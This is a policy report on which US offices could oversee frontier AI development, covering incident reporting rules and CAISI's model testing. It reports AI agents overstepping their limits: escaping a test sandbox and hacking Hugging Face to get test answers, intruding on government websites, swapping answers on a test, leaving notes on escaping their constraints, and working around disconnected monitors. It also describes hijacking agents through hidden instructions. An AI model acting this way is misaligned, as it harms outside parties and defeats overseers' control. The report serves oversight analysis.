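# Can the US Government or Military Oversee Frontier AI Development?

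## What overseeing frontier AI requires and which offices are meant to do it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it covers change quickly. A few companies, most of them American, build them. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A single general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software, answer questions about a virus and, once its developer connects it to the right tools, work through a long task on a computer by itself. People in the field call a model that works by itself in this way an agent.

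Models gain these abilities through training. Developers feed text and practice tasks to a very large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers until the network performs well. This takes weeks or months in data centres. Because nobody writes the abilities in line by line, the developers have to test the trained model to learn what it can do, and they can miss things. Neither a government official nor the engineers who made the model could look up whether it can help someone break into a power company's network.

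Overseeing frontier AI development means knowing what the developers are doing, judging whether it is dangerous, and being able to change it. An office that can only study models may still warn people who have the power to act, but it can't oversee development itself. Regulation, in which a public body enforces binding rules, is one form of oversight. A government can also get some of the way with voluntary agreements or the terms of a purchase, and Washington has mostly tried that route. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for lawmakers, describes a federal approach built largely on voluntary testing, partnerships with companies, and powers that agencies already had.

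### Where in a model's life an overseer could look

A model goes through training, internal use by its developer, testing, release, and use by customers, roughly in that order. Developers also test intermediate versions saved during training, and staff may use a new model to work on the company's own software well before customers see it. A company that sells access to a model can keep changing it after release. If the developer instead publishes the parameters, the result is an open-weight model, which anyone can run or modify, and neither the developer nor a government can recall the copies.

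American officials examine frontier models mainly around the time of release. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, has agreements that let it examine models before and after public release, as Edwards reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, has a similar emphasis. Developers may choose to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, according to the order's text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). A developer may also choose to approach the government earlier, about a model still "under development".

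Oversight that begins when a model is released may come too late. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, a TechRadar opinion article by an executive of the security company Mitiga. About half of those cases reached an outside party, and the systems involved included US State Department forms and an Australian government health portal. The executive, who sells security products, personally counts more than 80 cases. Even without that higher count, the companies' disclosures are enough to show that harm can begin before there is a product to inspect.

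The government has offered only advice for these earlier stages. In October 2026 CAISI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA published ten practices for handling AI incidents, from watching for unexpected activity to notifying the government. All ten are voluntary, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Representative Lori Trahan has been reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. These requirements would cover internal use, which a test just before release can miss.

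Overseeing development is harder than checking a finished product. A finished model stays the same during a test, but a model in development has many versions, which change from week to week. The evidence about them is in training plans, activity logs and staff messages, which the company owns and its rivals would value. An inspector has to work out which of these to request, understand them, and repeat the process as the model changes. This oversight would also burden companies and put their secrets in government hands. The Congressional Research Service warns that developers who join the June order's scheme may face more probing questions about how they design and train their models, and that a federal store of sensitive model details could become a target for attackers.

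### The comparison with car safety

Car safety regulation is an example of full oversight. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car-safety regulator, crashes cars carrying test dummies into walls and measures what happens to the dummies. It publishes the data and sets national standards. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, contrasts this with AI, where companies have shared details of their models with the government voluntarily.

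Federal car safety regulation has all the parts of oversight. The agency can obtain a car without its maker's cooperation, it employs people who can read the crash data, and its standards have the force of law. It does not approve each car before sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the federal standards, and the agency checks and can order a recall. Cars differ from AI because they have to meet a standard, someone outside the company can check whether they do, and failure has consequences, even though the government doesn't license each car.

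How much of this would carry over to AI is less clear. Engineers can learn a good deal about every car of a given design by crash-testing one, but a model's behaviour depends on what people ask of it, which tools they attach and how hard the tester tries. Using prompts, tools and computing effort to bring out a model's full ability is called elicitation. When a tester finds no dangerous ability, the model may lack it, or the tester may have given up too early. Publishing results can also be riskier for AI. Crash data help buyers and endanger nobody, but a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks would help attackers. Officials therefore have a legitimate reason to keep some results secret, though they could also use it as an excuse. An AI agent can also do damage far away while still in training if its developer has left it a path to the internet, whereas a car still in the factory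 does not injure people in another country.

### Skill, authority and four tests

An office that oversees frontier AI needs technical capacity, meaning the people, computing power, tools and model access to judge a system without relying on its developer's claims. It also needs institutional capacity, meaning the legal power, money, independence and continuity to act on that judgement. An office with only technical capacity can judge models well and still have no effect on them. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, credits CAISI with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington but notes that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to it.

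The same article reports that in 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology, on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested one of them only days before it went offline, and the results apparently had little influence on the decision. Transformer attributes the decision to a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Some of this rests on unnamed sources and other outlets' reporting, so the details could change. If this account is broadly right, CAISI was not the only weak point, because officials with the power to stop a model used it without paying much attention to the government's own testers.

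Four tests follow for any office that is supposed to oversee frontier AI.

1. Does it have access to the facts? This means the models, and for development also the plans, logs and incident records, early enough to matter and without depending on the developer's goodwill.
2. Does it have the skill to judge them? Staff have to design tests, elicit a model's full ability and notice when a company's account of its own system does not hold up.
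3. Does it have the power to act? Somebody must be able to delay a release, demand a fix or stop a training run, and the developer must have to comply.
4. Does it have enough independence and continuity to keep doing it? An office whose findings its superiors can bury, or whose staff leave with each new director, may pass the other tests one year and fail them the next.

No single agency has to pass all four tests. One office could have the access and skill and another the power, as long as findings pass between them in time. According to Transformer, that link failed over Mythos and Fable. The way federal offices are organized therefore affects whether oversight works.

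### The offices

No federal office is responsible for all oversight of frontier AI. The table lists the offices responsible for part of it, along with Congress, which could assign that responsibility by law.

| Office | Parent body | Role | Legal power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | National Institute of Standards and Technology, Commerce Department | Tests models and develops guidelines with industry | None; works by voluntary agreement |
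| NSA | Defense Department | Helps run classified cyber benchmarking; its director decides which models count as "covered" | Can designate a model, cannot make a developer hand it over |
| Super Intelligence Office (the Pentagon's AI office) | Defense Department | Speeds up military use of AI | None beyond what a contract gives a customer |
| National laboratories | Energy Department | Supply weapons science, computing and research | None |
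| Bureau of Industry and Security | Commerce Department | Administers export controls | Binding restrictions on who may receive a technology |
| CISA | Department of Homeland Security | Defends civilian federal networks, helps operators of critical infrastructure | None; its directives bind federal agencies |
| Science, cyber and task-force offices | White House | Advise the president and coordinate agencies | Only through powers the executive already has |
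| Congress | Separate branch of government | Legislates, funds and investigates | Can create binding duties and issue subpoenas |

CAISI comes closest to a dedicated overseer. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency that helps industry write voluntary technical standards. According to the centre's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is industry's main point of contact for testing and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Its duties also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A March presentation by NIST (2026) lists the spread of AI through the US economy first among the centre's focus areas. One office can both promote an industry and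 test its products, but the two jobs will sometimes conflict. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department for roughly that reason.

The centre is on its third name. The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, to assess AI risks and publish safety benchmarks. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus toward competitiveness and foreign threats. He complained at the time that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their writing, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk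 is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* explains, and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This section uses CAISI for all three periods. The centre's work seems to have changed less than its name, since Transformer's sources say it has kept testing frontier models much as it did under Biden.

It is less clear who runs CAISI. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head when Chris Fall resigned in July 2026, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). Lutnick had already invited two White House officials to manage it jointly, according to a report in The Information that Reuters covered in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

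The NSA, which gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects national-security networks, is part of the Defense Department, which this administration also calls the Department of War. The NSA has a role in the June order, and a related presidential memorandum directs its AI security centre, alongside the defence and energy secretaries and the Director of National Intelligence, to help companies secure their data centres and AI technology.

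The Pentagon's own AI office serves the department as a buyer and user of AI. The department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, as Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports. When it was still the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, its *Leadership* page described its chief's role as accelerating the department's adoption of data, analytics and AI. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg gave much the same reason when he placed the office under the research and engineering chief in August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Its staff may well need to know whether a model is reliable enough to buy, but that is quite different from supervising how a company builds one.

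Some of the Energy Department's laboratories design nuclear weapons, so they hold classified knowledge that testing AI for weapons-related abilities would require and that few outsiders can access. The department also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Its role in the June memorandum could extend to joint testing, though the laboratories could not require a developer to take part.

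To compel companies, the government has turned to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls. Besides the action against Anthropic's models, Commerce issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026 aimed at a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad, Lau and colleagues report. These controls govern who receives chips or models, but they don't give Commerce the power to inspect training runs.

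The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues directives that civilian federal agencies must obey. Under the June order, it also helps design the classified benchmarks and the voluntary framework for developers. It has had no Senate-confirmed director since January 2025. Trump nominated Michael LoSapio of the software company Palantir for the post, according to Executive Gov's *Palantir CISO Michael LoSapio Nominated to Lead CISA*.

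At the White House, the Office of Science and Technology Policy advises on technology and the National Cyber Director coordinates cyber policy. In October 2026, Trump added the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that reports to him and his chief of staff, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). Because these offices are close to the president, they can get agencies to act quickly or overrule them. But this doesn't give them the power to license developers, and the June order expressly creates no such power. The division of labour is also unsettled. The Treasury shares the lead on the order's voluntary framework, and the Congressional Research Service finds it unclear which organisations should do technical work such as building the benchmarks.

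Congress could settle that with a statute giving an office a permanent duty, a budget and the power to compel companies. Its committees can also subpoena documents and witnesses. When Transformer examined CAISI's position in 2026, Congress had not put the centre's responsibilities into statute, so an administration was free to change them. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and have promised to investigate AI companies. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming Democratic committee leaders are already lobbying against a special panel on AI, to protect their own jurisdictions.

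## Finding out what the companies are building

The public learns about a frontier model months after a company starts training it. Officials have five ways to find out sooner. They can require developers to report on their training, invite them to give notice voluntarily, collect incident reports, open investigations, or listen to employees who come forward. Training reports give officials plans and test results but little about how the model behaves from week to week. Voluntary notice can provide the same information, but only from companies that choose to give it. Incident reports can describe a failure in detail if the company noticed it. Investigators can demand documents that a company would rather not share, but they usually need a reason to start. Employees know about near misses and ignored warnings that may never reach a formal report, and they risk their careers by talking about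 them.

For just under 15 months the federal government required developers to report. Since January 2025 it has had to manage with the other methods.

### The reporting duty under Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from companies developing, or planning to develop, the most powerful models. Until the department settled on a better definition, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplying two numbers). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report their clusters' location and computing power.

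An AI chip of that period could perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. At this rate, 30,000 chips would take a little over three months to perform 10^26 operations. No publicly known model had passed the threshold when Biden signed the order, so the reporting duty was aimed at the next generation of models.

Developers above the threshold had to tell Commerce what they were training or planning to train, how they protected the work from theft, who held the finished parameters, and how the model had done in red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. They did not need permission to continue. The order also did not separately require them to report incidents, so if a model had escaped from a test, the company would not have had to tell Commerce promptly.

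An executive order normally binds federal agencies, not private companies. To reach companies, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence and collect information about the country's industrial capacity. Critics thought this stretched the act, which Congress had written to secure supplies, not to monitor commercial software. No court settled the question. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump rescinded the order. The Congressional Research Service records that he did so through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

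### Voluntary notice and the state laws

The closest federal replacement is the voluntary early access under Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme could miss a danger if major developers decline to take part, officials define the covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short. The Commerce Department's earlier testing agreements included only Anthropic and OpenAI.

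Notice tied to a release can also miss models that companies never plan to release. One of the models that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 was an internal research prototype that OpenAI (2026) says it never intended for the public. When no release is planned, a developer has no obvious moment to offer the government a look. Biden's rule would have covered such a prototype if its training had passed the threshold, whether or not the company planned to release it.

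States have passed the binding rules. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and uses Biden's figure of 10^26 operations to decide which developers it covers. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries give California some information about what happens before a model is released. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

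New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline, requiring developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. Its duties start on 1 January 2027.

SB 53 narrowly defines four kinds of incident. Theft of a model's parameters and loss of control over a model each count if they lead to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, where a catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer could plausibly argue that most of the 2026 incidents fit none of these definitions. California also exempts incident reports from its public-records law, so outsiders can't easily check whether a company has filed one. State officials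 may share the reports with federal agencies, but those agencies have no automatic right to them.

### How late outsiders learned in 2026

The incidents of 2026 show roughly how long news of an incident takes to spread. No US agency is known to have discovered any of the incidents in the table on its own.

| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | When others learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | FBI by 16 July, from Hugging Face; OpenAI contacted Hugging Face around 20 July |
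| Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | OpenAI, in a later review | Australia on 10 September; date for US officials unclear |
| Education Department civil rights site | Summer | Transluce, an outside research lab | OpenAI told the department in the weeks before 26 September |
| Census Bureau and SEC sites | Summer | OpenAI, in a later review | OpenAI told the agencies in the weeks before 26 September |
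| State Department visa forms | May and August | Anthropic reported it | Exact date unclear; public by mid-October |

While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, the models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block risky requests, and it had restricted the models' network access to an internal server for installing software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and worked their way to a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them.

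According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face caught the intrusion and published an account on 16 July, saying it had reported the matter to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report that relies partly on unnamed sources, says that OpenAI staff found clues in their own logs on the weekend of 18 to 19 July and that the two companies first discussed the attack on or around 20 July. OpenAI credits its own security team with discovering the activity, but two of Reuters' sources say OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's post. Both could be true if the post led staff to search the logs, but Reuters could not establish what prompted the search. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters report contained inaccuracies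 but did not specify them.

The FBI therefore heard about a break-in from the victim within days. OpenAI, a leading American developer, later disclosed that it had lost control of its models, which is more important for an overseer to know. OpenAI told Business Standard that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about the incident (*OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*). Revell's *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July.

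OpenAI also had earlier warnings. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* reports that the company's models were getting onto the open internet by 26 May, 46 days before the attack, and that an internal team noticed. OpenAI published this on 26 August and conceded that some of the early signals could have led to a quicker response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or did not act on. Neither OpenAI nor officials have said publicly that the company told officials about any of them before July.

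OpenAI took much longer to report the Australian case. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI notified the Australian authorities 84 days later, on 10 September, according to an Associated Press report carried in The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent reached patient records.

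CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* adds that OpenAI learned of the June activity only in August. So between 44 and 74 of the 84 days passed before the company knew, and between 10 and 40 passed after. A strict deadline would have shortened only the period after discovery. To shorten the period before it, OpenAI would have needed to watch its agents more closely, which seems hard even for a company that has every log. Reuters' sources say OpenAI often runs several evaluations at once, which produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up.

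The activity on US government sites was mostly less serious. An agent used login details it had found online to reach public Census Bureau data, and other agents reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on a forum, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. Transluce, which studies AI systems, found that an agent had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. OpenAI confirmed the Census and SEC cases and said it was still investigating the Education Department attempt. On 25 September, OpenAI said it had found no access to nonpublic SEC information and no changes to the agency's systems, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026). The Education Department's reviews found no effect on its site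 or databases.

The agencies should not be blamed too much for missing this. An agent reading a public page looks a lot like any other visitor, and a failed attack may leave nothing for a security team to repair. Metz, Stone and Bleiberg also note in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* that conventional security tools are better at recognising known malicious software and unusual behaviour than at dealing with a capable AI agent. But former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might intrude on government systems unintentionally, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*. An overseer would want to know about such episodes even when the data is public, because they show that a developer's controls have failed.

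People with no special access found quite a lot. Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used a wiki to swap answers on a timed test. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German researcher, then gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search the web for the odd names the agents used for themselves and the phrases they repeated. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group that says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). On 9 September, Satter and Seetharaman reported for Reuters, with contributions from six sets of investigators, that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten undisclosed sites to communicate. The company had kept this quiet for months, though the behaviour was closer to spam than to hacking.

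A federal agency could run the same kind of search cheaply. It would miss any agent that left no public traces, and it would still have to work out whose agents it had found. Transluce found more activity on sites of the Justice and Commerce departments and of five state governments, but could not tie all of it to OpenAI. Usually only the developer has the logs that would show whether an agent was its own. According to Metz and colleagues, OpenAI has told "dozens" of organisations that its agents may have affected their sites, and it expects its review to take months.

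Anthropic has had similar delays. One of its models sent Philadelphia police a tip about a murder that had not happened, and the company took more than two months to tell the police, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*. In another case, a test model submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form, one in May and 19 in August, but the department processed none of them.

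### The promised early-warning system

These cases were the first work of the White House's new Super Intelligence Force. In October its leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", as Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the task force's vice chairs, is to build a system through which developers would warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and other problems.

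The task force described reporting as a national security duty, not a voluntary step. It named no way to check compliance and no penalty for failing to comply, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays Axios' reporting through Anadolu Agency. The task force has no statutory authority of its own, as Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, and by the White House's account its first official meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. On 17 October its chair, Jay Clayton, pointed to the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Since mandatory reporting is still only under consideration, the October message is best read as a warning.

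Companies may still heed the warning. Clayton said officials told Anthropic to help the organisations its agents had affected and to prevent a repeat, and Anthropic told the task force that the activity had stopped. Companies that want federal contracts or fear export controls have reasons to respond when the White House contacts them. But a developer that has not been caught can still decide which incidents to report.

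Nothing made public by early December 2026 shows a working reporting system. Task force members met six companies on 3 December and agreed dates for hiring outside auditors, setting up internal controls and convening board committees, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The listed commitments include a process to ensure that models do not reach other systems "in unexpected ways", but no channel for telling the government when they do. The task force has until February 2027 to make its recommendations. Michael's system will need a definition of an incident, a deadline and an office that reads the reports. It will also need a rule for cases in which the company isn't sure what happened, since in 2026 companies were often unsure for weeks.

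### Investigations and insiders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can order companies to hand over documents and answer questions in writing, and it can go to court if they refuse. On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was conducting an industry-wide inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. Of the federal routes open in late 2026, an FTC inquiry comes closest to a binding demand for information. Its purpose is narrower than oversight, because the agency can ask whether a company misled customers about safety or treated them unfairly, and its questions will mostly concern past events. An inquiry also creates no continuing duty to tell the government about the next model.

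Criminal investigators also have strong powers, but criminal law is poorly suited to accidents caused by AI. The main federal computer-crime statute depends on whether access was intentional, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Justice Department announced a task force on 5 November to coordinate its AI investigations and act as its main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) by the law firm Bracewell. Bracewell thinks the task force's effect remains to be seen. It might at least stop one part of the department from failing to share facts that another part needs.

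A voluntary investigation covers only what the company agrees to open up. OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examine its agents' behaviour around the Hugging Face attack. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models (METR, 2026). But OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the episode of 26 May and the question of how OpenAI had investigated itself. A federal investigator could have asked about both.

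Insiders can fill some of these gaps. Sources for the July report in The Straits Times described an agent leaving notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. One source said that earlier tests had found cases of disconnected monitoring systems. OpenAI's first public account mentioned neither. Reuters could not determine whether these episodes were connected to the July attack. Leaks typically have this problem, because they give readers vivid details without the rest of the record.

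SB 53 protects some of these people. It bars developers from punishing employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report concerns about catastrophic danger to the state attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer on another team who finds something alarming may have less protection. In an open letter in June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, and that many of the risks that worried them were not illegal.

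### What should trigger a duty to report

A compute threshold is the easiest trigger to apply. Before training starts, a company knows how much computing it plans to use, and officials can check the figure it gives them against its chip purchases and electricity use. But the amount of computing is a rough guide to danger. As developers find ways to get more ability out of the same number of operations, a dangerous model may fall below a fixed threshold while many harmless ones exceed it. The amount of computing also doesn't show how a company is using the model. In July, the important facts were that OpenAI had switched off safeguards and left a route to the internet.

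Executive Order 14409 uses a capability threshold, which comes closer to the actual concern. It applies to models with strong enough cyber abilities, however much computing went into them. But only testing can show whether a model qualifies, so officials learn of the ability after it already exists, and a weak test can miss it. The threshold also leaves out other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and some of the trouble in 2026 involved tasks an ordinary agent can do, such as filling in a visa form.

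A duty to report incidents would apply to prototypes and modest models as well as flagship products, and it would cover their actual behavior rather than predictions about it. It would work only after something had gone wrong and the company had noticed. Unless the law also required companies to monitor their agents, the duty would give them a reason not to look closely for incidents.

A law can combine these triggers. SB 53 already uses compute to decide which companies must report and incidents to decide when, but it defines incidents too narrowly. If the definition had included any escape from a test environment, whether or not anyone was hurt, the reporting period would have started on 26 May, when OpenAI's team saw its models on the open internet. OpenAI would have had to report to officials by 29 May under a 72-hour deadline, or by 10 June under California's 15-day deadline, a month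 before the attack on Hugging Face.

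## Testing models at the Commerce Department's AI centre

A reporting rule based on a model's capabilities requires someone to measure them. CAISI is responsible for most of the federal government's unclassified testing. Its staff have tested models from leading American developers since 2024, often before release, but the public has seen only a small part of the results.

### How an evaluation works

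Testing an unreleased model starts with a voluntary agreement. The centre announced its first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. The agreements cover joint research and work in classified settings as well as testing, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By May 2026, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. NIST does not explain what counts as one evaluation, so the total could include both quick checks and long studies.

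The Commerce Department soon removed details of the May agreements from its website without explanation, The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reports. White House officials had told CAISI to remove the announcement while they finished the June executive order, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, whose report Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models.

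Once an agreement is in place, the developer gives CAISI access to the model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a July report on a Chinese model that also scores three American ones, shows most clearly how this works. CAISI downloaded the Chinese model and ran it on its own servers. It reached the American models through cloud services, sending prompts and getting back answers. Testers who use a cloud service have to trust that the company has connected them to the right version of the model.

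Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests and run separate programs that monitor conversations and block some of them. An attacker may get around both safeguards, so testers want to know what the model could do without them. NIST says developers frequently give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed. For the July report, CAISI had the blocking programs switched off but left the trained refusals in place. A model could therefore have refused a task it was able to do, so the scores are better read as a minimum. When CAISI tested GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026, it switched to a version with fewer refusals whenever the model refused a request, according to OpenAI's system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards.

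The testers then choose tasks. CAISI takes some from public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule, and writes others itself. Three of them show the range:

- ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. The model receives a flawed copy and the patch that repaired it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can.
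- CTF-Archive has 285 difficult "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model breaks into a flawed program to find a hidden piece of text.
- PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, requires the model to rewrite a working program in another programming language.

Elicitation comes next. A bare model can only produce text, so testers connect it to a program, called a scaffold, that runs its commands and returns the results. CAISI mostly used a standard scaffold from Inspect, a free testing toolkit that UK AISI built. The testers also decide how much effort to put in, which can greatly change the result. In January 2025 the centre described attempts to hijack an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by hiding instructions in material it read. The best existing attack worked 11 percent of the time. When testers designed new attacks for that model, the rate rose to 81 percent.

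The effort put into a test also includes computing, which testers measure in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. CAISI allowed a million "weighted" tokens for each capture-the-flag puzzle, counting the model's output in full, new input at 23 percent, and all input, including reread text, at another 2 percent. UK AISI allows 50 million tokens for its comparable tasks. The two limits are closer than they look, because a model that only reread text could get through nearly 50 million tokens on CAISI's budget. But a working model also writes, so CAISI's limit is probably tighter. UK AISI found that scores were still rising as models approached its limit, which suggests that both institutes understate what an attacker willing to use more tokens could get from a model.

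Software scores most of the tasks automatically. To combine different benchmarks, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and it assumes that the model succeeds with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI rescales the abilities so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points above it should succeed about 91 percent of the time. This puts models on a single scale even when they have not all taken the same tests, but it assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. That assumption doesn't hold well for a model that is very good at one kind of hacking and poor at another.

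Other agencies contribute through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which CAISI convenes. The Biden administration set it up in November 2024 with members from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. NIST says evaluators from across government can take part in tests and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. CAISI needs them because a weapons chemist may see danger in an answer that a computer scientist would miss. NIST doesn't describe the taskforce as having any power to approve or block a model.

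Finally, CAISI tells the developer what it found, and the developer decides what to fix. This can work well. In September 2025 OpenAI described two security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking the agent could have controlled that computer and impersonated the user on websites the user had logged into. CAISI's attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

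### What CAISI and UK AISI have found

Both institutes have tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, two of the strongest models of spring 2026. The CAISI scores below come from its July report, and the UK AISI scores from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

| Test | Tester | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag puzzles (hard subset of CTF-Archive) | CAISI | 70.5% ± 2.7 | 65.6% ± 2.8 |
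| Expert-level hacking tasks | UK AISI | 71.4% | 68.6% |
| Building attacks on browser software (ExploitBench) | CAISI | 40.7% ± 1.1 | 57.2% ± 1.1 |

On the puzzles and expert tasks, the two institutes got similar results with different problems. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher each time, but by less than the margin of error. If CAISI's ± figures are standard errors, as they are in its charts, its 4.9-point gap on the puzzles has a standard error of about 3.9 points, so chance could easily explain it. Mythos Preview's 16.5-point lead on ExploitBench is more than ten times its standard error, so the model does seem to have been better at turning a known flaw into a working attack. An official who saw only one of these tests would have misjudged how the models compare.

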